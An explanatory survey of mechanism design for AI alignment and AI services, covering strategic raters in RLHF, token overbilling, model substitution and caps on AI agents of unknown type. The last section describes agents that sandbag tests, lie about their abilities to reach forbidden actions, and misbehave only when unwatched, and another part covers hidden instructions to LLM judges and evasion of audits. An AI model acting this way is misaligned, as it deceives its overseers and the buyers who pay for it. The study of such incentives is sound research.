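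In one of their examples, rescaled here to whole numbers, answer A has 2 units of accuracy and 2 of friendliness, while answer B has 3 of accuracy and none of friendliness. One rater cares only about accuracy and the other only about friendliness, each with a weight of 1. A is worth 2 to each rater, for a total of 4, and B is worth 3 to the first rater and nothing to the second, for a total of 3. A method that maximises total value chooses A.

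The first rater prefers B and can get it by pretending to dislike friendliness, consistently picking the less friendly of two equally accurate answers. If the method infers a weight of −1 on friendliness, A appears to be worth 0 to this rater and 2 in total, so B wins with 3. The first rater gains 1 and the second loses 2.

A method that instead maximizes the value to the worst-off rater has the same weakness. Suppose the second rater gives both features a weight of 1/2. A is worth 2 to each rater, while B is worth 3 to the first and 1.5 to the second, so the method chooses A. If the first rater again claims to dislike friendliness, A appears to be worth nothing to that rater, and the method switches to B.

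A rater who lies about their preferences can do far more damage than they gain. Suppose four raters each value answer A at about 10 and answer B at nothing, while a fifth values A at nothing and B at 0.1. B also has a great deal of some feature that nobody cares about, such as a particular turn of phrase. The fifth rater claims to care about that feature as much as the other four together care about what A offers. If B has very slightly more of that feature than A has of what the four value, B wins, and the total value falls from about 40 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad in this way. Their proof lets the liar claim to care as strongly as everyone else combined, so a tight cap on each rater's weights would reduce the harm.

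### What strategy-proofness costs

With enough features, the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies again. If every answer has a feature of its own, a rater's weights can put the answers in any order, just as a voter can rank the candidates in any order in an ordinary election. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this to prove that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total value.

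Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Choosing this shared answer would produce a total value of 9.9, compared with about 1 for any rater's favourite.

A strategy-proof method can't reliably find the shared second choice. In 1978 Gibbard extended his theorem to rules that use chance. He showed that any such rule that is strategy-proof must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that can choose only between two answers fixed in advance. Dictatorships give a total of about 1 here. A rule with two fixed answers helps only if the shared second choice is one of them, which is very unlikely when there are many possible answers.

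If no rater assigns any answer a negative value, random dictatorship always achieves this 1/k. The rule draws a rater at random and picks their favourite answer, so each rater has a one in k chance of getting the answer they value most. The bound describes the worst case, and raters who mostly agree lose little because any of them would choose much the same answer.

### Taking a median over many features

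Kleine Buening and colleagues get round their own bound by assuming more about what the model can do. Their algorithm is called the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the set of weights that best explains a rater's choices. It has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
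3. For every combination of weights within those margins, take the median weight for each feature.
4. Choose the model behaviour whose worst score across all these medians is highest.

The crucial assumption is that the company can set each feature anywhere within a fixed range without affecting the others. The company then makes the model as friendly as it can if the median weight on friendliness is positive, and as unfriendly as it can if the median is negative. In effect, the raters take a majority vote on each feature, and exaggerating doesn't give anyone extra votes. If three raters give friendliness weights of 1, 2 and −10, the model becomes friendlier because the median is 1, even though the mean is about −2.3.

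The method would be exactly strategy-proof if the company knew the weights that each rater chose to report. But the company has to estimate them from a limited number of comparisons, so an honest rater with a weak preference may appear to have the opposite one. Raters can guard against this by exaggerating. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might end up doing, because a lie could push the model towards almost any behavior.

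If k honest raters each provide n comparisons, the average value falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times √(d/k) plus another constant times k√(d/n), ignoring logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. Adding raters reduces the first term and increases the second. A company that doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term from growing.

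The preprint's proof assumes that the median approaches the mean as more raters join. That is true if opinions are spread evenly around the mean, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of people give friendliness a weight of 1 and 40% give it −4. The mean is −1 and the median is 1, and hiring more raters doesn't close the gap. The median limits exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong feelings that are real.

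The box is a demanding assumption too. Suppose the only possible answers are the earlier A, with 2 units of accuracy and 2 of friendliness, and B, with 3 and none. Three raters have these weights:

| Rater | Weight on accuracy | Weight on friendliness | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 6 |
| Q | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| R | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The median weights are 1 and 0.8, which give A a score of 3.6 and B a score of 3. P prefers B and can get it by claiming not to care about friendliness. The median weight on friendliness then falls to 0, and B wins by 3 to 2. P gains 0.4, but the total value to the three raters drops from 15.6 to 12. The median can also leave out features that raters care about. If each of three raters cares about a different feature and is indifferent to the other two, every median weight is zero, and providing any of the three features adds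 nothing to the score.

The preprint contains theorems but no experiments. It also assumes that the company knows the relevant features and that raters' values are weighted sums of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave more complicated values to future work.

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weighted sums but replace the box with a vote on each question the system will face. A rater's weights determine which of two answers to each question they would prefer, and a majority or similar rule selects the answer. Misreporting can't help a rater, because voting against their own preference can only make the answer they like less more likely. There may be no single model that follows every vote exactly, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one can come as close as desired to the votes' combined effect on each person's welfare.

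They also show that ordinary RLHF can resemble random dictatorship. If raters always pick the answer they prefer, and the same group judges every question, a model that copies the votes gives each answer as often as a randomly drawn rater would pick it. Raters then gain nothing by lying. The incentive to lie returns when the company uses the scores to find a single best answer, as in the example with X and Y.

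### Raters who don't try

All these methods assume that raters know what they prefer, but a rater who earns a flat fee per comparison can save time by not reading the answers. This is moral hazard, because the company sees the choice but not the effort behind it. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models a rater who chooses how much care to take and studies what payment would make careful work worthwhile. The company mixes golden questions, whose correct answers it already knows, in with the others.

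For example, suppose a careful rater gets 90% of golden questions right and a guesser gets half right. The company includes ten golden questions and pays a bonus for at least eight correct answers. The careful rater earns the bonus 93% of the time and the guesser about 5% of the time. If careful work costs the rater 10 in time and effort, a bonus of 11.50 is just enough to make it worthwhile. But the bonus does little about raters with an agenda, who can answer the golden questions correctly and lie about contested ones, for which the company has no agreed answer.

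In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model effort and honesty together and name three properties that a payment scheme should have. "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" appears to mean that raters can't settle into answering without looking at what they are rating. "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" is a form of the usual requirement that honesty be each rater's best strategy if the others are honest. "Effort Competitiveness", judging by its name, concerns whether effort is worthwhile for the rater.

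A payment scheme needs a separate condition to deter raters from answering without looking. Suppose a company pays two raters 1 each whenever they agree. If both read carefully, they agree 80% of the time, and if reading takes effort worth 0.1, each nets 0.7 on average. If only one stops reading, they agree half the time and that rater earns 0.5, so careful work is an equilibrium. But if both always pick the answer on the left, each earns 1 without reading anything.

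Manyika and colleagues propose a framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three conditions. It is a peer scoring method, a type of method that pays people according to how their reports relate to those of others.

A company can also try to remove bad ratings after collecting them. Fujisawa et al. (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, applied a detection method to HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human comparisons of chatbot answers. They found substantial noise, and removing the suspect labels improved the results of several training methods. The method was accurate in controlled tests, where researchers knew which labels were wrong. Wrong labels are harder to define in real ratings, because a label that disagrees with most others may be a mistake, a lie or an honest minority opinion.

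### People who change to suit a classifier

People who know how a system makes decisions can also steer it without rating anything, by changing the information it receives. *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Moritz Hardt and three co-authors, gave an early formal account of this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury announces a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. The Contestant then decides whether to spend money or effort changing those features to be accepted. The Jury wants its decision to match what the Contestant deserved before making any changes.

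Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone whose true credit score is at least 60. Applicants can inflate their scores, and will add up to 20 points to get a loan. If the bank sets its cutoff at 60, everyone with a true score of at least 40 gets a loan. If it sets the cutoff at 80, only those with a true score of at least 60 get one. The bank then lends to exactly the people it wanted to, but applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 have to inflate them to get loans they already deserved.

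A bank that doesn't anticipate this inflation may reach the same cutoff gradually. With a cutoff of 60, applicants with true scores between 40 and 60 all inflate their scores to exactly 60. The bank sees that borrowers with a score of 60 often fail to repay, so it raises the cutoff slightly, and most of the same people inflate their scores slightly more. This continues until the cutoff approaches 80.

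The solution also depends on everybody being able to inflate their score equally easily. If one applicant can add 30 points and another only 5, a cutoff of 80 accepts the first with a true score of 50 and rejects the second with a true score of 70.

Hardt and his co-authors could find near-optimal classifiers efficiently when costs had a simple structure they called separable, as in the first version of the bank example. For costs in general, they proved that finding one is NP-hard, even if the Jury already knows the correct decision for every person. This means that no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

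*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) strengthens this result by proving that even a local optimum, a classifier that no small adjustment would improve, can be hard to find. No algorithm can always find one in a reasonable time unless a whole class of step-by-step improvement problems turns out to be easy. Like the earlier result, this concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out good solutions in ordinary ones.

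In the Jury's game, every change a Contestant makes counts as gaming, because the correct decision depends only on the original features. In reality, some changes are improvements. An applicant who pays off a debt becomes a safer borrower, but one who moves it to an account the bank can't see does not. If both raise the score by 10 points, and hiding the debt costs 1 while paying it off costs 3, a bank that looks only at the score encourages applicants to hide their debts. If the bank raises the cost of hiding a debt to 4 by checking other accounts, applicants who still want the extra points will pay theirs off. The bank needs to know which features cause people to repay, and it may not be able to learn this from past data on which features go along with repayment.

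### Whose preferences should count

A company could make its training perfectly strategy-proof by always following the wishes of one employee. Strategy-proofness gives people no reason to lie, but it doesn't determine whom the company should ask or how much each answer should count. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this question by assuming that the raters are representative of the population the model should serve.

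The choice of rule matters even when everyone takes part. Suppose a system affects ten people and can give answer A or answer B. Compared with B, A leaves eight of them better off by 2 each and the other two worse off by 5 each.

| Rule | How often the system gives A | Change in total value | Loss to each of the two | Strategy-proof? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | +6 | 5 | Yes |
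| Highest total value | 100% | +6 | 5 | No |
| Random dictatorship | 80% | +4.8 | 4 | Yes |
| Highest total value, but nobody may lose more than 1 | 20% | +1.2 | 1 | No |

Only the rules that take account of how much people lose give them a reason to exaggerate. If the two people each claimed a loss of 10, A would appear to lower the total value by 4, and the system would always give B under either of these rules. Both strategy-proof rules leave the two people with large losses, and the only rule in the table that protects them also gives them a reason to lie.

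*Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions. One method in this field is to list properties that any reasonable rule should have and check which rules have them. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* does this for reward models and finds that the Bradley-Terry-Luce model and its broad generalisations lack basic properties of this kind.

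Ordinary RLHF can overrule a majority. Suppose three of five raters rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to each of the others, but Y wins 7 comparisons and X wins 6, so Y gets the higher score. Some people would call that a failure, while others would welcome a result that nobody ranks last. Social choice theory can define both properties precisely, but people still have to decide which matters more.

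Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest that designers start from a system's effects on people's welfare. Designers would first state how much each person's welfare should count and what limits to place on harm to individuals or groups, then derive a training method from those choices. To compare the effects on welfare, the researchers applied several such methods to data on people's preferences about kidney allocation, the distribution of donated food, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others).

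Their approach relies on a theorem John Harsanyi proved in 1955. If a society's preferences follow the standard rules for rational choice under uncertainty, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, its preferences must be a weighted sum of individual ones. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In RLHF, the estimation method can set them by accident. Since the Bradley-Terry-Luce model interprets more consistent answers as stronger preferences, adding up the estimated values gives less weight to people who find a question difficult and answer it differently on different days.

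Designers must also choose which of a person's preferences should count. A rater may care about the answers a chatbot gives other people and want it, for example, to refuse them advice on contraception. *Aggregation*, a Stanford textbook chapter, discusses such "nosy preferences". A strategy-proof rule would lead this rater to report the wish honestly, but the company would still have to decide whether to act on it. Letting each user adjust their own chatbot would avoid some of these conflicts, but patients waiting for a donated kidney have to share one allocation system.

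## How can buyers of AI services get the quality they pay for?

Providers of commercial language models usually charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, and they count the tokens themselves. A provider can raise its profit by running a cheaper model than the one it advertises, by doing more work than the question needs, or by overstating the count. All three are forms of moral hazard, because the buyer sees only the answer and the bill.

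### Paying only for answers that pass

Suppose a buyer wants short computer programs and tests each one automatically. A good model costs the provider 3 cents per program, and 90% of its programs pass the test. A cheap model costs 1 cent per program, and 50% pass. If the buyer pays a flat 4 cents per program, the provider earns 1 cent with the good model and 3 cents with the cheap one, so it runs the cheap one.

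Suppose the buyer pays t cents for each program that passes and nothing for the rest. The provider's average profit per program is 0.9t − 3 cents with the good model and 0.5t − 1 cents with the cheap one, so the good model is at least as profitable when t is 5 or more. At t = 5, the buyer pays an average of 4.5 cents per program for work that costs the provider 3 cents.

The extra 1.5 cents equals what the provider could earn by cheating with the cheap model, which brings in an average of 2.5 cents at 5 cents a pass and costs 1 cent. The buyer has to pay this premium because limited liability rules out fines. If the buyer could pay 3.5 cents for a pass and fine the provider 1.5 cents for a failure, the good model would bring in 3 cents on average and the cheap one 1 cent, which would only cover their costs.

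The premium can lead a buyer to give up quality that is worth its cost. The buyer could get the cheap model's work for 1 cent on average by paying 2 cents per pass. The good model costs the provider 2 cents more, but the buyer has to pay 3.5 cents more on average to get it. If a working program is worth 7 cents to the buyer, the higher pass rate is worth 2.8 cents. That is more than the provider's extra cost but less than the buyer's, so the buyer settles for the cheap model.

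A check that fails the cheap model more often reduces the premium. The good model passes 90% of the time in every row here:

| Cheap model's pass rate | Payment per pass (cents) | Average payment (cents) | Premium (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 70% | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| 50% | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 40% | 4 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 3 | 0 |

The buyer can also judge programs in batches of ten, as with the golden questions for raters. At least eight programs pass the original check 93% of the time with the good model and 5% of the time with the cheap one. A payment of about 32.3 cents for eight or more passes just covers the good model's cost for the batch on average, so the buyer no longer pays a premium. This works only if the provider chooses its models before seeing any results, because otherwise it would switch to the cheap model as soon as eight programs had passed.

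### Contracts built from statistical tests

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) worked out the general theory in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*. The buyer announces a payment for each possible quality score, the provider picks a model, and an automatic evaluator scores the answer. They proved that the best contract pays a fixed sum when the score passes a statistical test that distinguishes the wanted model from its substitutes. If a substitute passes the test with probability FP, the wanted model passes with probability TP, and the provider can save at most b by substituting, the lowest average payment is b/(1 − FP/TP). In the example, this is 2/(1 − 50/90) = 4.5 cents.

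To use the formula, the buyer needs only an upper limit on the saving, not the provider's actual costs. Unlike Carroll's principal, who didn't know what the agent could do, this buyer knows the provider's options but not their costs.

Saig and colleagues estimated how much more a buyer pays when they don't know the provider's costs. They used three sizes of CodeLlama, a family of programming models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and assumed the buyer wants the largest. A buyer who doesn't know the costs has to assume that the middle model saves the provider as much as the smallest one does, when it actually saves less. This raised the payment by 14.9% on MBPP, a set of 974 entry-level programming problems, and by 14.7% on HumanEval, a harder set of 164. The contract was more expensive for the easier problems because the smaller models did nearly as well as the largest and were harder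 to tell apart from it.

The contracts for conversation were based on scores from 1 to 10 that GPT-4 had given to Llama 2 models on 80 multi-part questions. When the buyer didn't know the provider's costs, the cheapest contract cost an average of $4.82 per million tokens. It paid $12.20 for answers with the top score and nothing for any others, which might deter a provider that dislikes risk. Another contract paid nothing for poor answers, a base rate for most, and a bonus for the best. It never paid more than $6.63, but its average was higher, at $5.48.

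These figures are based on old models and on costs estimated from energy use. The contracts also assume that the buyer knows how often each model gets each score. Benchmarks provide these frequencies for their own questions, but a buyer's questions may be quite different.

### Why the unit of payment matters

Most providers charge a fixed price per token, but the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question with "Damascus", written as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and double the charge for the same word. Competition can make overreporting more tempting, because a provider that reports twice as many tokens can advertise half the price per token, collect the same amount per answer, and take customers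 from honest rivals.

One remedy would be to make providers publish the probability that the model gave each token, so that buyers could challenge unlikely splits. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. They tested a simple method for doing this on 600 prompts, using settings that make a model's answers more varied. For a small Llama model, the overcharge was up to 11.2% when the model could choose among the most likely tokens making up 99% of the probability. When they lowered that limit to 95% and 90%, the overcharge fell to 1.8% and 0.28%.

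They also prove that charging per character removes the incentive to misreport tokens. Suppose the bill is the sum of the token prices and, as is usual, every character is also a valid token. If "Dam" costs less than "D", "a" and "m" together, the provider gains by reporting three tokens when the model wrote one. If "Dam" costs more, the provider gains by reporting one token when the model wrote three. Honest reporting is always best for the provider only if each token costs as much as its characters combined. The simplest way to meet this condition is to charge the same price for every character.

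A provider can switch to per-character pricing without changing its average profit margin. If its answers average four characters per token, a price of $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. Its margin then varies from answer to answer, because its costs still depend on tokens. If its margin was 20% before the switch, it now loses money on any answer with fewer than 3.2 characters per token. In the experiments with the small Llama model, this happened with 7.6% of answers, and these answers tended to be in languages other than English. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for some scripts, though people who use those scripts might object.

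Payment per character removes the gain from splitting tokens, but the provider still profits from a cheaper model or a longer answer.

### Answers that are longer or costlier than they need to be

A hidden instruction to explain at length can increase the bill even if the provider counts every token correctly. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of lengthening answers on four open models. Each method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

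One audit detects whether a provider is stretching its AI service's answers without disclosing it. The audit asks each question twice, once as it stands and once with a request that normally produces a longer answer. If the provider is already stretching its answers, the request adds much less length than usual. In tests, the audit caught 85.1% of the stretching on average and wrongly flagged honest services less than 2% of the time. It flagged 7 of 15 commercial services. Stretching here includes any undisclosed intervention that lengthens answers, even one meant to improve them, so a flag doesn't prove that the provider intended to overcharge.

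Extra computing can also cost more than the improvement it brings is worth. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) describes a provider that can answer a set of questions with 70% accuracy for $0.25 or with 90% accuracy for $1. It charges the buyer its costs plus 25%, and the buyer values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. Its only rival offers worse value in either case. The cheaper mode would leave the buyer with a net benefit of $1.09 and the provider with a profit of 6 cents. The provider chooses the expensive mode because its profit rises to 25 cents, although the buyer's net benefit falls to $0.55. Their combined benefit falls from $1.15 to $0.80.

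Artola Velasco and colleagues propose an auction in which providers bid both a quality and a price. The provider whose offer is worth the most to the buyer after payment wins. The buyer pays the dollar value of the winner's quality minus the after-payment value of the runner-up's offer. As in Vickrey's auction, the winner's own price bid doesn't affect what it receives, so each provider does best to choose the most worthwhile mode and bid its true cost. In the example, the first provider offers its cheaper mode, worth $1.40 to the buyer. The rival's best offer is 50% accuracy at a cost of $0.50, which is worth $0.50 after payment. The buyer therefore pays $0.90, and the combined benefit returns to $1.15. The provider gets $0.65 of this and the buyer gets $0.50, slightly less than the buyer got before the auction. The auction makes the best use of the computing but guarantees the buyer no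 more than the runner-up could have offered.

In simulations with small open models, ordinary competition was up to 19% less efficient than the best possible arrangement. The auction depends on a platform that can verify the quality each provider promises, so the buyer still needs a reliable way to check quality.

### Finding out which model is running

Substitution is a particular risk when buyers go through an intermediary. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) linked 187 academic papers to 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers they tested. They also checked answers from 24 model offerings against model fingerprints, the characteristic ways in which particular models respond,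 and 11 failed. They caution that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but can't prove it, and that poor accuracy can have causes other than substitution.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 intermediaries selling access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They compared the intermediaries' answers with official ones and flagged 7 of the 10 intermediaries that undercut official prices and 2 of the 10 that didn't. The sample wasn't random, and a gap this large would appear about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. When they retested 35 intermediary-model pairs 11 to 18 days later, 7 had gained or lost a flag, so a service that passes once may not pass again.

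Five of the intermediaries also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. At $5 per million tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 30 cents to each request. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six services, and every charge matched the reported tokens at the listed price. One of these charges included surplus tokens, but a buyer who checked it against the reported count would have found no error. Wu and colleagues can't tell whether the service added hidden text or changed the count.

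A provider is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper version of a model for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) examines quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely. With well-chosen questions, a single answer exposed the quantised version of one small model 42% of the time. If the provider uses that version for a tenth of requests, each question has a 4.2% chance of exposing it, and an auditor needs about 72 questions for a 95% chance of detecting it at least once. If the provider uses it for one request in a hundred, the auditor needs about 710. With less suitable questions, detections were barely more common than false alarms.

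Tests for model substitution can raise false alarms because honest providers also alter a model's answers, for example by changing how much randomness they allow or adding standard instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses the fact that such changes mostly affect a whole batch of answers, while occasionally substituting another model produces a few answers that are unusual for the advertised one.

### Bills for text the buyer never sees

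Many models write long reasoning before they answer, and some providers charge for all of it but show the buyer only a summary. Paying per character wouldn't help, because the buyer can't count hidden characters either.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed an audit to detect misreported token counts, in which a trusted third party queries the provider repeatedly. They prove that the audit always catches a provider that misreports and rarely accuses an honest one. But Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, attacked this audit and overstated the token count by 50.85% without triggering it, even when the reasoning was fully visible. This result is hard to reconcile with the proof. Hoque and colleagues explain it by arguing that the audit checks whether reports are consistent overall, which doesn't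 show that each bill is correct.

Hoque and colleagues also attacked two audits designed for hidden reasoning. In the worst case, a provider could pass while overstating the amount of reasoning by 1,469% on average, so a bill that should be $100 would come to about $1,569. These audits rely on material from the provider, such as samples of its reasoning, and the provider can choose material that passes. They conclude that buyers need evidence the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could certify what the provider ran, a cryptographic proof could confirm the computation, or a third party could run it again.

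### Providers that work to the check

Even a check outside the provider's control measures only part of what the buyer wants. Under the contract that pays 5 cents for each program that passes, the provider could train its cheap model on similar tests until it passes 90% of the time, though many of its programs still fail in real use. The provider would then earn 3.5 cents per program with the cheap model and 1.5 cents with the good one. Raising the payment wouldn't change its choice, because both models pass equally often and the cheap one costs 2 cents less.

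When a language model judges the answers, a provider can train its model to write in the style the judge prefers, or hide instructions to the judge in an answer. Providers can also game checks on a model's identity. Wu and colleagues cite GhostPrint, a method that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint, and they warn that an intermediary may behave differently when it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues try to prevent such recognition by making their audit questions resemble ordinary requests.

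A buyer can also keep some checks secret and delay payment until they are complete. Suppose the buyer owes $45 for 1,000 programs, and pays nothing if an expert review finds that the provider trained its cheap model specifically to pass the tests. The provider could save $20 by cheating but would risk losing $45, so the review has to catch cheating at least 44% of the time to deter it. But the buyer would save $45 by falsely claiming that the provider cheated, so both sides need a reviewer who gains nothing from either verdict.

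## What rules suit an AI agent whose aims and abilities are unknown?

A provider of AI services wants money, and its customers know roughly which cheaper models it could substitute. But someone who lets an AI agent write code or manage an inbox may not know the agent's aims or everything it can do. Both emerge from training, and nobody specifies them in advance.

Bergemann and colleagues design rules for an agent whose type has three parts: its preferences, the actions it can carry out, and how much it will learn about the situation before it acts. The designer is unsure of all three but has probabilities for them. The designer's main tool is a reward schedule, which assigns a number to each action. The agent adds this number to whatever the action is already worth to it and picks the action with the highest total. A reward of minus infinity prohibits an action. A reward schedule can therefore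 describe both how developers reinforce some behaviour more than others in training and how users decide which of their files an agent may open.

### Honesty and obedience together

Unlike a bidder in an auction, who has nothing left to do after bidding, an AI agent still has to act after it reports its type. It receives a plan with an action for each situation it might face, learns which situation it is in, and then acts. The rules have to make it worthwhile both to report honestly and to follow the plan, and checking these two conditions separately isn't enough.

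Suppose a company sets rules for two kinds of coding agent. A basic agent can only fix small bugs. An advanced one can also rewrite whole modules and break into the payroll database, which the company doesn't want. The company puts a heavy penalty on opening the database in the rules for advanced agents, but leaves it out of the rules for basic agents because they couldn't get in anyway. An advanced agent's payoffs might then be as follows:

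| What the advanced agent reports | If it then obeys | If it then opens the database |
|---|---|---|
| That it is advanced | 5 | −10 |
| That it is basic | 3 | 8 |

The agent's payoff falls from 5 to 3 if it only lies and to −10 if it only disobeys, but rises to 8 if it does both, which Bergemann and colleagues call a double deviation. The company can prevent this by prohibiting access to the database in both sets of rules. It loses nothing by doing so, because an honest basic agent could never have used the database. More generally, the designer can prohibit every action that isn't part of the plan for the reported type.

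This works only for actions that the designer can observe. AISI asks how to think about which of an AI system's actions rules can cover. Bergemann and colleagues answer with a grid that shows how precisely the designer can measure the agent's action and the situation it faced. If the designer can measure both exactly, it can reward each combination separately and get the behaviour it wants, but rewards are useless if it can measure neither. Most of their examples assume that the designer sees the action but not the situation, so it can't check whether the action was appropriate.

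### Ability can be hidden but not faked

A "report" in this theory is anything the agent does beforehand that the rules respond to. It can be a test score, an action submitted for approval, a record built up during a trial period, or behaviour in training. An agent can understate its abilities by deliberately failing a test, but it can't pass a test that is beyond it. No such limit applies to what it reports about its aims, since a biased agent may be able to behave like an unbiased one for as long as a test lasts.

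Researchers have found that some models deliberately underperform on tests, which is known as sandbagging. Similar patterns can arise even if an agent doesn't understand its situation. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they will tend to keep models that misbehave only when nobody is watching.

The standard proof of the revelation principle assumes that a participant who lies about its type is assigned moves it could have made anyway. That isn't true if a weak agent can claim to be a strong one. Bergemann and colleagues therefore let each agent report only the types it can imitate, and they require the plan for each reported type to contain only actions that type can carry out. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced the restriction on reports in 1986.

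The proof then also assumes that if A can pass as B, and B can pass as C, A can pass as C. This means A can send any message that B could have sent under the old mechanism. So every lie available in the new mechanism matches something the agent could have done in the old one, where it wouldn't have gained from it. The designer can still restrict the search to rules under which agents are honest and obedient, and has fewer lies to deter than in the standard theory. Bergemann and colleagues leave it to future work to rule out worse equilibria of such rules, including those in which agents collude.

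They also work out exactly which behaviour a designer can bring about. Let G_A(B) be what an agent of type A would expect to gain under the reward schedule meant for type B, if it then acted in its own interest. For two types that can each pass as the other, the condition is

[G_A(A) − G_A(B)] + [G_B(B) − G_B(A)] ≥ 0.

In words, the amounts the two types would lose by swapping reports have to add up to zero or more. Suppose A would get 5 from its own schedule and 6 from B's, while B would get 7 from its own and 4 from A's. A gains 1 by lying and B loses 3, so the losses add up to −1 + 3 = 2. The designer can make both honest by adding a flat bonus of 2 to A's schedule, because each then gets 7 by being honest and 6 by lying. If B would instead get 7.5 from A's schedule before any bonus, the sum is −1.5 and no bonus works, because any bonus large enough to make A honest also increases B's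 gain from lying.

The same test applies to longer cycles, in which each type can pass as the next and the last can pass as the first. A similar condition ensures that, after an honest report, the agent uses what it learns as the plan prescribes. A computer can quickly check whether any rules would produce a given pattern of behaviour, but finding the best pattern is harder.

If B can't pass as A, there is no cycle and the condition doesn't restrict the designer. The designer can give A whatever bonus it needs to be honest, because B can't claim it. Tests that only a capable agent can pass are therefore valuable, even though a capable agent can fail them on purpose.

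### When a strong agent poses as a weak one

Bergemann and colleagues apply this to an agent that takes a test before deployment. The agent's action can be thought of as spending money on a project. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the human's loss is the square of the difference between that amount and what the agent spends. The agent learns the right amount but wants to exceed it by a fixed sum, called its bias. Its ability is the most it can spend. Because the human can't check the right amount, they can only cap the agent's spending, and the cap may depend on the test score.

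Raising the cap does harm when the right amount is just below it, because a biased agent then spends up to the limit, but it helps when the right amount is above the cap. These effects balance when the distance from the cap to 1 equals the agent's bias. For an agent whose bias and ability are known, the ideal cap is therefore the lower of its ability and 1 minus its bias.

In the paper, ability varies continuously. This example adapts the model to two equally likely types, and its figures are not from the paper.

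| Case | Agent | Ability | Bias | Ideal cap | Best achievable cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent is more biased | Weak | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| | Strong | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| Strong agent is less biased | Weak | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| | Strong | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the human wants to give low scorers a cap of 0.8 and high scorers a cap of 0.6. But the strong agent wants to spend more, so it would score low on purpose to get the 0.8 cap. The human therefore does best by setting one cap for all agents. The average of the squared biases is (0.01 + 0.16)/2 = 0.085, and its square root is about 0.29, so the best common cap is about 1 − 0.29 = 0.71.

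If the human knew each agent's type, the average loss would be about 0.042. A common cap of 0.71 raises it to 0.047, and naively offering caps of 0.8 and 0.6 raises it to 0.049, because both agents end up with 0.8. If the human always spent 0.5 without an agent, the average loss would be about 0.083.

In the second case, the ideal caps work. The strong agent passes the test because a high score earns it the looser cap. The weak agent would also prefer the looser cap, but it can't pass the test. The average loss is therefore the same as if the human knew each agent's type.

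Bergemann and colleagues prove that both results hold in general. Testing is as good as knowing the agent's type if bias falls as ability rises, but no better than a single cap if bias rises with ability. They also consider the case where agents of middling ability are the most biased. In one example, bias starts at 0.08 for the weakest agents, climbs to 0.48 and returns to 0.08 for the strongest. Agents in the middle then share a cap, while the strongest get a looser one because their scores show they aren't in the middle group.

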